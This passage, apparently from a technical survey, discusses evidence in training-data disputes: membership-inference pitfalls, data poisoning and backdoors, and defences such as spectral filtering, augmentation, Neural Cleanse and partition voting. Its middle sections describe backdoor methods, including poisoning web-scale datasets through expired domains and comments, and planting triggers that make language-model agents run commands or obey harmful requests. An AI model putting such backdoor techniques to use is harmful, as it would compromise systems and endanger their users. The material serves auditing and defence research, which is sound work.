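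The Gutenberg and LAION-MI collections are more worrying, because their creators had tried to make the two groups alike. All the Gutenberg books first appeared between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg added the non-members to its site later, after it had changed some web links in the preface from ".htm" to ".html". Even without the preface, the text of the books gave a TPR of 16.6% at an FPR of 1%. A hospital that changed its record software between its old and new notes could have the same problem. For LAION-MI, the creators selected captions that were hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions could still be matched to their group, and an audit with a strict threshold depends heavily on unusual records.

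These results show that the evaluations can't distinguish a score that responds to training from one that responds to the age or format of a text. The published attacks may still detect training data, but a vendor accused on such evidence could run a blind classifier on the hospital's two sets of notes and make the same objection.

### Non-members from close to the cutoff

A shorter time gap reduces the difference between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues (2024) studied OpenLLaMA, whose training data end in February 2023, by comparing scientific papers from that month with papers from March. Their best attack identified 2.5% of members at an FPR of 1%. The blind attack by Das and colleagues reached 2.7%, so even a one-month gap left a small difference. For example, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a label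 from the template of a conference with a March deadline.

Zhang and colleagues object that this approach can test very little of an owner's data. It covers only what the owner published just before the cutoff, and the developer may have last collected data from that owner much earlier. A newspaper could then test a month of articles that the developer never had, while years of its older articles were in the training set. A model is also more likely to have memorised the older articles, since copies have had time to spread across the web.

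The stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include material from after the cutoff, so some supposed non-members may be members. This error would tend to hide real use, because it makes the two groups more alike.

The approach suits the hospital better than the newspaper. If the hospital sent its notes to the vendor in one batch, it knows the exact date of the transfer. It could compare notes from the week before with notes from the week after, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. However, two weeks may provide too few notes for a powerful test.

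### Unpublished drafts

Maini and colleagues suggested that writers could use their unpublished drafts as the held-out set. But a final version usually differs from a draft in quality and structure, so a model might predict the final version better even without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues add that publishing a text also changes what other people write, which is a less obvious problem.

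Suppose that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". The two versions of the book would then be perfectly comparable before publication. Even if a developer removes every excerpt of the book from its training data, the model will probably still predict the published version better than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because it has trained on reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. An auditor who compared the model's predictions on the two versions would then falsely accuse the developer of training on the book. To calculate the test's actual false positive rate, the auditor would have to rewrite everything the book influenced, replacing Harry with Leo, and then retrain the model.

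The same doubt applies to a real lawsuit, in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that OpenAI had trained on them. A model could learn enough from a book's Wikipedia page to summarise the book.

This objection is strongest for famous works. It is less of a problem for the hospital, because few people write about a patient's notes online. The hospital would still have to consider other sources, such as a published case report about the same patient or summaries that another vendor produced from the same notes.

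### Records that resemble the disputed one

A test can have a low false positive rate (FPR) overall but a much higher one on records similar to those it flags. Rezaei and Liu (2022) illustrate this with a courtroom scenario in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. An auditor gives the judge a list of images that the test identified as members, along with evidence that the test has a low FPR. The developer then searches a public collection for similar images that were not in the training set and asks the judge to run the test on them.

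Rezaei and Liu tested this on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. One attack compared the model's loss on each image with the average loss of reference models trained without that image. Its FPR was 0.003% on the auditor's own data but about 5.5% on the similar images, roughly 1,800 times as high. For LiRA, the FPR rose from 0.034% to about 1.1%. Both attacks still classified most of the similar images correctly, but an auditor who had promised the judge three false accusations per 100,000 images would lose credibility if the actual rate were one in 18.

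They conclude that current attacks are better at detecting that a model has memorised a group of similar records than at showing which of those records it trained on. Liu and colleagues' results on near-copies of news articles fit this conclusion.

Forensic scientists have dealt with similar problems, and when they calculate the chance that a DNA match is a coincidence, they allow for differences between populations in how common genetic variants are. Rezaei and Liu also cite research on matching ammunition to guns, in which examiners' false positive rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the choices and 1.5% when it could be missing. Evaluations of membership attacks usually resemble the first design because they include all the true members, while a real auditor may hold only records that resemble them. A hospital that flags a note about a rare disease should therefore measure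 its false positive rate on other notes about that disease, even if this leaves it with few comparisons.

### What a comparable held-out set can repair

These problems are much smaller when chance alone decides which records the model trains on. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues chose at random which document of each pair to insert. With their near-perfect reference model, a test on only 13 pairs would detect the insertion 80% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. With a reference trained on the same data in a different order, the test needed 14 pairs. With the published model from before mid-training, which an outsider could actually obtain, it needed 87.

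In the same experiment, Banaei and colleagues also ran the test without matching, comparing non-members from StackExchange with 13 scientific papers that they had not inserted. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind.

Differences in file format can also mislead an auditor. In one part of the experiment, the inserted papers were in the typesetting language LaTeX, while the papers left out were in text extracted from PDF files. A model that had trained on neither group could separate them with an AUC of 0.84. When Banaei and colleagues put both groups in the same format, the AUC fell to just under 0.5, about what guessing would give.

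Setting a threshold from an assumed distribution, instead of from real non-members, can produce far more false accusations than intended. Banaei and colleagues divided each document's score by an estimate of its noise, then tested a threshold that assumed non-members' scores followed a standard normal distribution. It should have flagged 1% of non-members but flagged 48%, because training on related documents had raised their scores too.

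Zarzecki and colleagues found a similar error with Polish language models. They tested five base models that had not yet reached alignment, the late stage of training in which developers adjust a model's answers. Dataset inference still flagged part of an alignment dataset as training data for all five.

Cebere and colleagues show how to calculate the effect of such differences. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a record belongs to the member group, judged from its features $x$ alone. After the auditor also examines the model $\theta$, the odds of membership are

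$$\frac{\Pr(\text{member}\mid x,\theta)}{\Pr(\text{non-member}\mid x,\theta)} = \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}\times\frac{p(\theta\mid x,\text{member})}{p(\theta\mid x,\text{non-member})}.$$

Only the second factor is evidence from the model. If a note's vocabulary alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that it belongs to the older group, and adding the model's evidence raises the odds to 18 to 1, the model contributed only a factor of 2.

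They applied a correction based on this formula to a small GPT-2 model, using generated text as the non-members. After 150 epochs of fine-tuning, the uncorrected analysis implied that $\mu$, the measure of leakage in Gaussian differential privacy, was at least 1.86. The corrected values were between 0.67 and 0.76. At an FPR of 1%, a $\mu$ of 1.86 corresponds to a TPR of 32%, and the corrected values to 5% or 6%. An auditor who ignores the differences between real and generated text can therefore greatly overstate how much the model leaks.

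The correction works only if the two groups overlap. Cebere and colleagues prove that an audit is impossible when the groups do not overlap at all. They also examined a comparison between emails from the company Enron, which are in the Pile, and emails from a separate spam collection. Classifiers could tell the two apart from the text alone with an AUC of about 0.98, and after correction no evidence of leakage remained. Even an official test set may not be comparable to the training set. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, one test set comes from the same cameras as the training set, yet a classifier could distinguish them with an AUC of up to 0.85.

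Their method also measures leakage about records already known to be members, so the hospital could not apply it directly to disputed notes. Other people can show that an estimate of $\pi(x)$ is wrong, but generally nobody can certify that it is right.

### How far this answers the objection

An owner who plans ahead can largely answer the objection by creating a comparable held-out set. Before sharing any more notes, the hospital could randomly choose half of its patients and share only their notes. The two groups would then differ in date, doctor or software only by chance. The auditor could get a p-value without retraining the vendor's model by randomly reassigning patients between the groups, as Niu and colleagues do with documents.

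Zhang and colleagues accept that a held-out set can give a sound test if the owner draws the released data at random and the release does not influence the rest of the training set. They therefore object mostly to dataset inference that uses held-out sets assembled afterwards. A small p-value in the hospital's test would show that the model depends on which patients' notes the hospital shared, but not whether the vendor trained on the notes themselves or on something other people derived from them.

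The hospital can't do this for notes it has already handed over. It could compare them with later notes, after checking whether a blind classifier can tell the two groups apart. If the classifier can, the hospital should not accuse anyone based on the audit. If it can't, some doubt remains, because a difference too small for the classifier to detect can still produce a low p-value when there are thousands of notes.

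Matched non-members do not make it safe to accuse a developer over individual documents either. If only 0.2% of the documents tested were members, more than 99% of those flagged by Banaei and colleagues' basic comparison at an FPR of 1% would be non-members. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a TPR at a low FPR is an average that guarantees nothing about a single inference, and aims instead to control the rate of false identifications in a whole set of records. When Banaei and colleagues limited the false discovery rate to 5%, their basic comparison flagged no documents, even when half of the candidates were members.

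### Dishonest owners and developers

The methods above assume that both sides provide honest data. Zhao and colleagues warn that an owner could deliberately supply a held-out set that differs from the disputed data and use the resulting false positive to accuse a developer. Depositing a sealed record of the random draw with a third party before sharing the notes would make it harder for the hospital to change the comparison later. In *DATABench*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine dataset auditing methods and found none reliable against determined opponents, including parties making false claims.

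A developer may also try to refute a claim that is true. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) asked whether a developer could produce a training log that omits the disputed record yet leads to a nearly identical model. They call such a log a proof of repudiation, and a third party can check it by repeating the recorded steps. They could produce valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

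Kong and colleagues argue that this is enough to raise reasonable doubt about a membership claim. But the log shows only that the developer could have reached the model without the record, and in these experiments the record was in the training set. A court would have reason to ask also for original records of the training. Kong and colleagues removed one image at a time from small datasets, so their results do not show that a vendor could use this method to cast doubt on a claim about 10,000 notes. The method also failed for outliers, which are often the records membership inference detects best.

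## Poisoning and backdoors: how altered training data changes a model

A hospital that compares disputed notes with other notes has to account for every difference between the two groups. If it alters notes before sharing them, it can instead look for an effect that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. This approach uses techniques from poisoning attacks.

### What an attacker may want

Suppose an attacker can alter some of the X-rays in a training set. The attacker might try to make the model misread more X-rays of every kind. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misread one chosen X-ray, such as a particular patient's, without changing its other answers. With a backdoor, the model would call any X-ray healthy if it carried the trigger, such as a small mark in the corner.

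Damaging a model's overall performance tends to require the most data and is the easiest attack to notice. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier result in which an attacker who could change 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. A developer who tests the model would see such a drop. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) points out that large networks are also hard to damage this way because they can memorise odd examples without doing worse on clean ones.

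In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured general damage to language models as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. When poison makes up a share $r$ of the training data, the rise is roughly $k\,r^{a}$, where $k$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and the length of training. The measured values of $a$ were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues propose that rare, extreme examples in the data explain this. One would expect $a$ to be 2, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum and the harm from a small shift in the parameters grows with the square of the shift. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The researchers had to use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

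### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker who controls only data can't set the model's parameters directly. The attacker has to choose changes to the data so that the developer's own training produces the desired model, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write it for images as

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i^{t},\theta(\Delta)),\,y_i^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

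$$\text{where }\theta(\Delta)\text{ is the }\theta\text{ that minimises}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The second line describes the developer, who trains on $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. $F(x,\theta)$ is the prediction that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes for an image $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $\Delta_i$ is the attacker's change to image $i$, and is zero for every image the attacker does not control. The developer looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on this altered set. The resulting parameters, $\theta(\Delta)$, depend on the attacker's changes.

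The first line describes the attacker, who wants the model to assign the labels $y_i^{\text{adv}}$ to $T$ target inputs $x_i^{t}$. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the changes the attacker is allowed to make, with limits on how many images may change and how much each pixel value may change.

In a targeted attack on one image, $T$ is 1. For a backdoor, the target inputs are many different images with the trigger added. An attacker who wants general damage would instead maximise the loss on ordinary inputs. A data owner who wants to leave a detectable sign in a model has the same kind of problem, but aims for a recognisable response.

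Solving the problem exactly would require calculating how every changed pixel affects training from start to finish, which is not feasible for a deep network. Geiping and colleagues estimate that even one earlier approximation took as much computation as 8,893 ordinary passes through the training data. Practical designs therefore use shortcuts that need less computation.

### BadNets: a visible patch and a changed label

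The simplest shortcut is to choose the changes to the training data by hand. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some of the images in a training set, added a small bright mark to the corner of each copy and changed its label. On handwritten digits, the resulting models gave the altered label to more than 99% of marked images. When the backdoor linked one digit to one wrong label, the error rate on unmarked images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an ordinary model's.

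The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training data. Gu and colleagues did not look closely for the smallest share that would work, because their attacker was a contractor who controlled the whole training process. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs, 75 marked images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough.

Some filters in the first layer of the digit models responded specifically to the mark. Clean images never contained the mark, so training on them did not penalize the link between it and the false label. This probably explains why a backdoor needs so little data, whereas an attacker who wants general damage has to outweigh the clean examples.

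Gu and colleagues also built road-sign detectors with backdoors. When stop signs had a sticker on them, the detectors classified more than 90% of them as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

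A backdoor can partly survive retraining for a new task. After Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored detector on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The corresponding figures for a detector that never had a backdoor were 72.7% and 70.2%.

### Clean-label poisons

Anyone who looks at the altered images in BadNets can see that their labels are wrong. A clean-label poison is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary, correctly labelled example.

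Shafahi and colleagues made such poisons by feature collision. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to assign a class. The attacker picks a target, such as a photograph of a fish, and slightly alters a photograph of a dog until its features nearly match those of the fish. The altered photograph still looks like a dog to a person, so it gets the label "dog". Training on it shifts the last layer's boundary so that this region of feature space is classified as "dog". The unaltered fish photograph lies in the same region, so the model now classifies it as a dog too.

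This worked for all 1,099 targets that Shafahi and colleagues tried, with one altered image among about 1,800, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of only 0.2% from 99.5%. However, the conditions were unusually favourable because they retrained only the last layer, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images and so could fit every image, including the poison.

When all the layers could change, a single poison failed because the early layers learned to separate it from the target again. About 50 poisons, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, succeeded about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10, where they made up 0.1% of the training images. The attack worked better on unusual targets, succeeding on 70% of the aeroplane pictures that the model had been least sure of, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. Models also tend to memorise atypical examples.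 Both effects may occur because there are few similar images to constrain the model's answer.

Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, works on the training steps instead of the features. If an attacker could put the target into the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would push the model towards the desired error. Gradient matching alters $P$ other images, all correctly labelled, so that their average gradient imitates that push:

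$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^{t},\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\ \approx\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

If this held throughout training, each step that improved the model on the altered images would also make the error on the target more likely. In practice, the attacker can match only the direction of the gradients, and only for a model that has already been trained. Images altered this way still affected new networks trained from scratch.

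Altering 0.05% of the images in ImageNet produced the planned error 80% of the time, although no pixel changed by more than 8 on a 0–255 scale. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% for feature collision under the same conditions.

The attack's success depends on knowing what kind of network the developer will use. In a CIFAR-10 test with smaller changes, the attack worked 45% of the time on the type of network used to make the poisons but 8% of the time on another type. Geiping and colleagues raised the success rate on the other type from 8% to 35% by preparing the poisons on several types at once. When they uploaded poisoned data to a commercial Google service that does not reveal its models, the intended wrong label was the top prediction in only one of five runs. A data owner has the same difficulty when they don't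 know what model a developer will train.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Feature collision and gradient matching, as described here, each affect one chosen image. Tsipras and colleagues wanted a trigger that works on any image, without false labels. Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled pictures of birds does not achieve this, because the model can recognise the birds without learning to use the trigger. Even when they added the trigger to 25% of the pictures in the class it was meant to produce, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

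They therefore made the marked pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method altered each picture slightly, in the way that most increased a separate classifier's error, and another used an image generator to blend it slightly towards a different class. A person could still see a bird, but the trigger was easier for the model to learn than the bird. During training, the model's loss on these pictures was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the model was relying on the trigger.

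With 75 altered pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, the first method exceeded 50% success for half of the classes. A fainter trigger needed about 300 pictures, or 0.6%. The attacks had no apparent effect on ordinary accuracy unless every picture in the class carried the trigger, in which case the model could no longer recognise the class without it.

The trigger can be much fainter in the training data than in the test images. Whenever the faint version worked on more than 20% of test images, a fully visible version worked on nearly all of them. This helps a data owner, who wants to alter the released data as little as possible but can query a suspect model with any image.

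### Altered data in web-scale datasets

These experiments assume that the altered data reach the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could put them there. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images later. By then, some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them could serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

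The researchers tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M and left the real datasets unaltered. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the altered copy. The model misclassified a chosen image as planned 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had carried out such an attack and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied now include checks that reveal whether an image has changed. These checks would also expose marks that an owner adds after a dataset is published, so the owner would have to mark the images before publication.

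Text is vulnerable too, because temporary edits to Wikipedia can end up in the periodic copies that developers use for training. But Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comments across the web in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a recent crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the affected pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of crawled pages. A data owner who marks text on its own website doesn't need a comment section, but filters like these could still discard most of the marked pages.

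### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously described poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would need to write an enormous amount of text to reach the same percentage.

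Researchers trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make a model output gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models trained on the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

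The result also held for a second backdoor, which made a Pythia model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues added it through continued training, varying the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the dilution of the poisoned data by clean data.

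The figure of 250 applies to backdoors that trigger a simple response, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *SilentCall* (2026) examined backdoors that make AI agents take hidden actions, planted during the fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model. Across 161 runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples, and success became common only from about 1,000.

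In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the model, acting as an agent, run a command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and gave each finished agent 32 attempts per prompt. For their more effective design, the table shows the share of prompts on which at least one attempt produced the command.

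| Model size | Trigger: ordinary text | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the response look more common than it is. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of producing the command, 93% of prompts would produce it at least once. The amount of poison was also large, equivalent to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant a simple response in a base model, but a complex response that must survive post-training may need many more.

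The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted became stronger as models grew, but Graf and colleagues found that a different kind of poison became weaker. They trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, with no trigger. After instruction tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Later training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data, although the two studies also differ in their models and training.

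### Why a backdoor can serve as evidence

Backdoors have three properties that make them useful to a data owner.

Altering a small share of the training data is enough to change a model. If the number of altered examples matters more than their share, a hospital doesn't need to know how much other data the vendor has. A hospital with 10,000 notes would have to alter 2.5% of them to supply 250 examples, even if the vendor had billions of other documents. An owner with only a few files can't supply that many, and training the model to give a subtle response may require more.

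Poisoning barely changes the model's normal accuracy. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter models scored an average of 58.5% on general benchmarks after poisoned pretraining and 58.3% after clean pretraining. A developer who measures only ordinary performance would have no reason to suspect the data, and the owner's legitimate partners would lose little accuracy by training on it. The planted response could still cause harm, so an owner would have to choose one that could not endanger a patient.

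A model is very unlikely to give the planted response unless it was trained on the altered data. When Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to models trained without poison, none produced the planted command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. If models trained on the altered data gave a planted response 90% of the time and other models 0.1% of the time, one such response would make the odds that the developer used the data 900 times higher. The auditor can also test the trigger on many inputs, whereas a targeted poison affects only one.

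The third property depends on which response the auditor counts. In the road-sign experiments, the sticker alone reduced the accuracy of a detector without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%. An auditor who treated any mistake as a sign of training on the altered data would therefore accuse innocent developers. A model is much less likely to give a specific planted answer by accident. Hu and colleagues tested only one unpoisoned model of each size, so their results can't show how every model trained without the altered data would behave. An owner can reduce this doubt by choosing the trigger or the planted answer at random and keeping the choice secret, because other training data would then be unlikely to link the two.

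## Defences against poisoned data: filtering, augmentation and certified training

A developer who trains on data from many sources may train a backdoor into a model without knowing it. To guard against this, the developer can filter the data, change how the model trains, or search the finished model for triggers. A hospital that marks its records before sharing them must account for these defences, because they may weaken the mark or expose it. Some of these techniques can also help the hospital test for its mark.

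### Filtering out suspicious examples

Suppose an attacker adds a small trigger to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The class "bird" then contains many birds and a few planes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found a way to separate the two groups. Raw pixels vary too much for this, but a network trained on the pictures learns that the trigger predicts "bird", so the trigger strongly affects the features the network computes. The filter has five steps:

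1. Train a network on all the data and record the features $R(x_i)$ that one of its later layers computes for each example $x_i$.
2. Within each class, subtract the class average $\bar{R}$ from each example's features.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these differences vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that lists them.
4. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
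5. Remove the highest-scoring examples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and train a new network on the rest.

If the birds lie within 2 units of the average along $v$ and the planes lie 6 units away, the planes score 36 and the birds at most 4.

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, and suppose that neither group's features have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. A squared distance of at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ between the averages is then enough. For this guarantee, the averages must be about $8\sigma$ apart when 10% of the class is poison, and about $24\sigma$ apart when 1% is. The distance is larger with less poison because a few poisons add little to the overall variance, so they are less likely to determine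 the direction $v$.

The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, and the filter usually removed all or nearly all of them. In one of the worst cases, 57 of 250 poisoned planes remained in the bird class, but the retrained network classified only 2.0% of triggered planes as birds, down from 74.2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93%.

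The filter also discards clean data. A developer who expects up to 250 poisons removes 375 examples from every class, including classes with no poison. In medical data, the removed examples could include records of rare diseases, which also have unusual features.

Correctly labelled poisons are much harder to filter. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to examine. The filter flagged 135 images per class, but in most tests none of these was a poison. In the best test, it found almost half of the poisons. It missed most of the poisons because their features were too close to those of ordinary images in the class.

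### Mixing images during training

Some common forms of data augmentation make poisons less effective without identifying them. Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.7, mixup blends a healthy X-ray and one showing pneumonia into a double image labelled "70% healthy, 30% pneumonia". CutMix instead pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and weights their labels by the area each image covers.

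Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested mixup and CutMix against a backdoor on CIFAR-10 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). They put a small patch on every training picture in one class, and the resulting network assigned all patched test pictures to that class. CutMix reduced that share to 36% and raised accuracy on clean pictures from 85% to 94%, while mixup made no difference. When only 10% of the class had the patch, the attack's success rate was 57% with ordinary training, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix. CutMix often cuts the patch apart or covers it, whereas mixup leaves a faint copy that the network can still associate with the class.

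Mixup did better against gradient matching, which alters correctly labelled images to cause an error on one target. Borgnia and colleagues also tested an adapted version of the attack that prepares the poisons on a network trained with the same defence.

| Training method | Success of basic attack | Success of adapted attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
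| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with erased patches | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise setting | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on whichever has the highest loss. It offered the best protection against the adapted attack but reduced accuracy by 6 percentage points, so the claim in the paper's title holds only for the milder methods. Each success rate comes from about 20 runs, so a measured rate of 45% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 25% and 65%.

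### Training against simulated poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, went further and made new poisons throughout training, so that the model would learn to withstand them. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a batch of examples and split it at random into "poisons" and "targets".
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
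3. Use a known poisoning attack to alter the poisons slightly, so that training on them would push the model towards the wrong label.
4. Train the model on the altered poisons and the targets, all with their original labels.

The developer does not need to know which examples a real attacker has altered, or to have any data known to be clean. The extra computation is limited because five rounds of alteration per batch are enough, compared with 250 in the original gradient-matching attack. The simulated attacker can work with the current model, while a real one has to guess what the model will look like.

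Mixup is a special case of this method in which the simulated attack overlays a faint copy of the target on each poisoned example. Geiping and colleagues report that their defence withstood attacks adapted to it and lost less accuracy than DP-SGD. The defence protects only against alterations up to a size the developer chooses in advance.

### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can't filter training data it never receives. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) shows how to look for a backdoor using only the model and some clean images. In a model with a backdoor, a small patch is enough to make the model classify any image as the attacker's chosen class, while getting it to choose any other class usually takes a much larger change.

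For each class $y_t$, the method searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. The altered image is $(1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$, and the search minimises

$$\ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images $x$. The first term is the model's loss on the class $y_t$, and it falls as more of the altered images land in that class. The second penalises large masks. The method adjusts $\lambda$ until the pattern moves more than 99% of images into the class.

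The last step compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose a model has seven classes and the search finds masks of 12, 78, 85, 100, 104, 118 and 130 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 18. Multiplying 18 by 1.4826 gives about 26.7, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The smallest mask is 88 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 88/26.7, or 3.3. Wang and colleagues treat a class as infected if its mask is unusually small and its index exceeds 2.

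All six backdoored models tested had an index above 3, and the clean models stayed below 2. In the four models poisoned with a white square, the recovered pattern was in the right place and looked similar to the original. For handwritten digits, it covered about 12 pixels of the original 16. In the other two models, which had a different kind of backdoor, the recovered pattern was much smaller than the original and in a different place, but it still triggered the backdoor.

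A cut-off of 2 is loose if the model has many classes. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the method found the infected class but also flagged 23 others. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, we would expect about 29 clean classes to fall that far below the median. The experiment also included only five different clean models. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would flag none of the five about one time in six.

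The search assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) write in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods like this miss triggers such as a change in an image's style.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The defences so far work against some attacks and fail against others. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that holds however an attacker designs the poisons, as long as there are few enough of them. The developer uses a fixed rule to assign each training example to one of $k$ parts, based only on that example's content, and trains a separate model on each part. The models then vote on each new input. Inserting or deleting one example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

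Suppose a developer divides X-rays into 25 parts, and for a new patient 16 models vote "pneumonia" and 9 vote "healthy". An attacker who changes three votes reduces the majority to 13 against 12, and the answer is still pneumonia. A fourth changed vote would reverse it. The answer therefore has a certificate of 3. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the certificate is

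$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

or one less if this many changes would produce a tie that the runner-up wins. Altering an image counts as deleting one example and inserting another, so it may change two votes.

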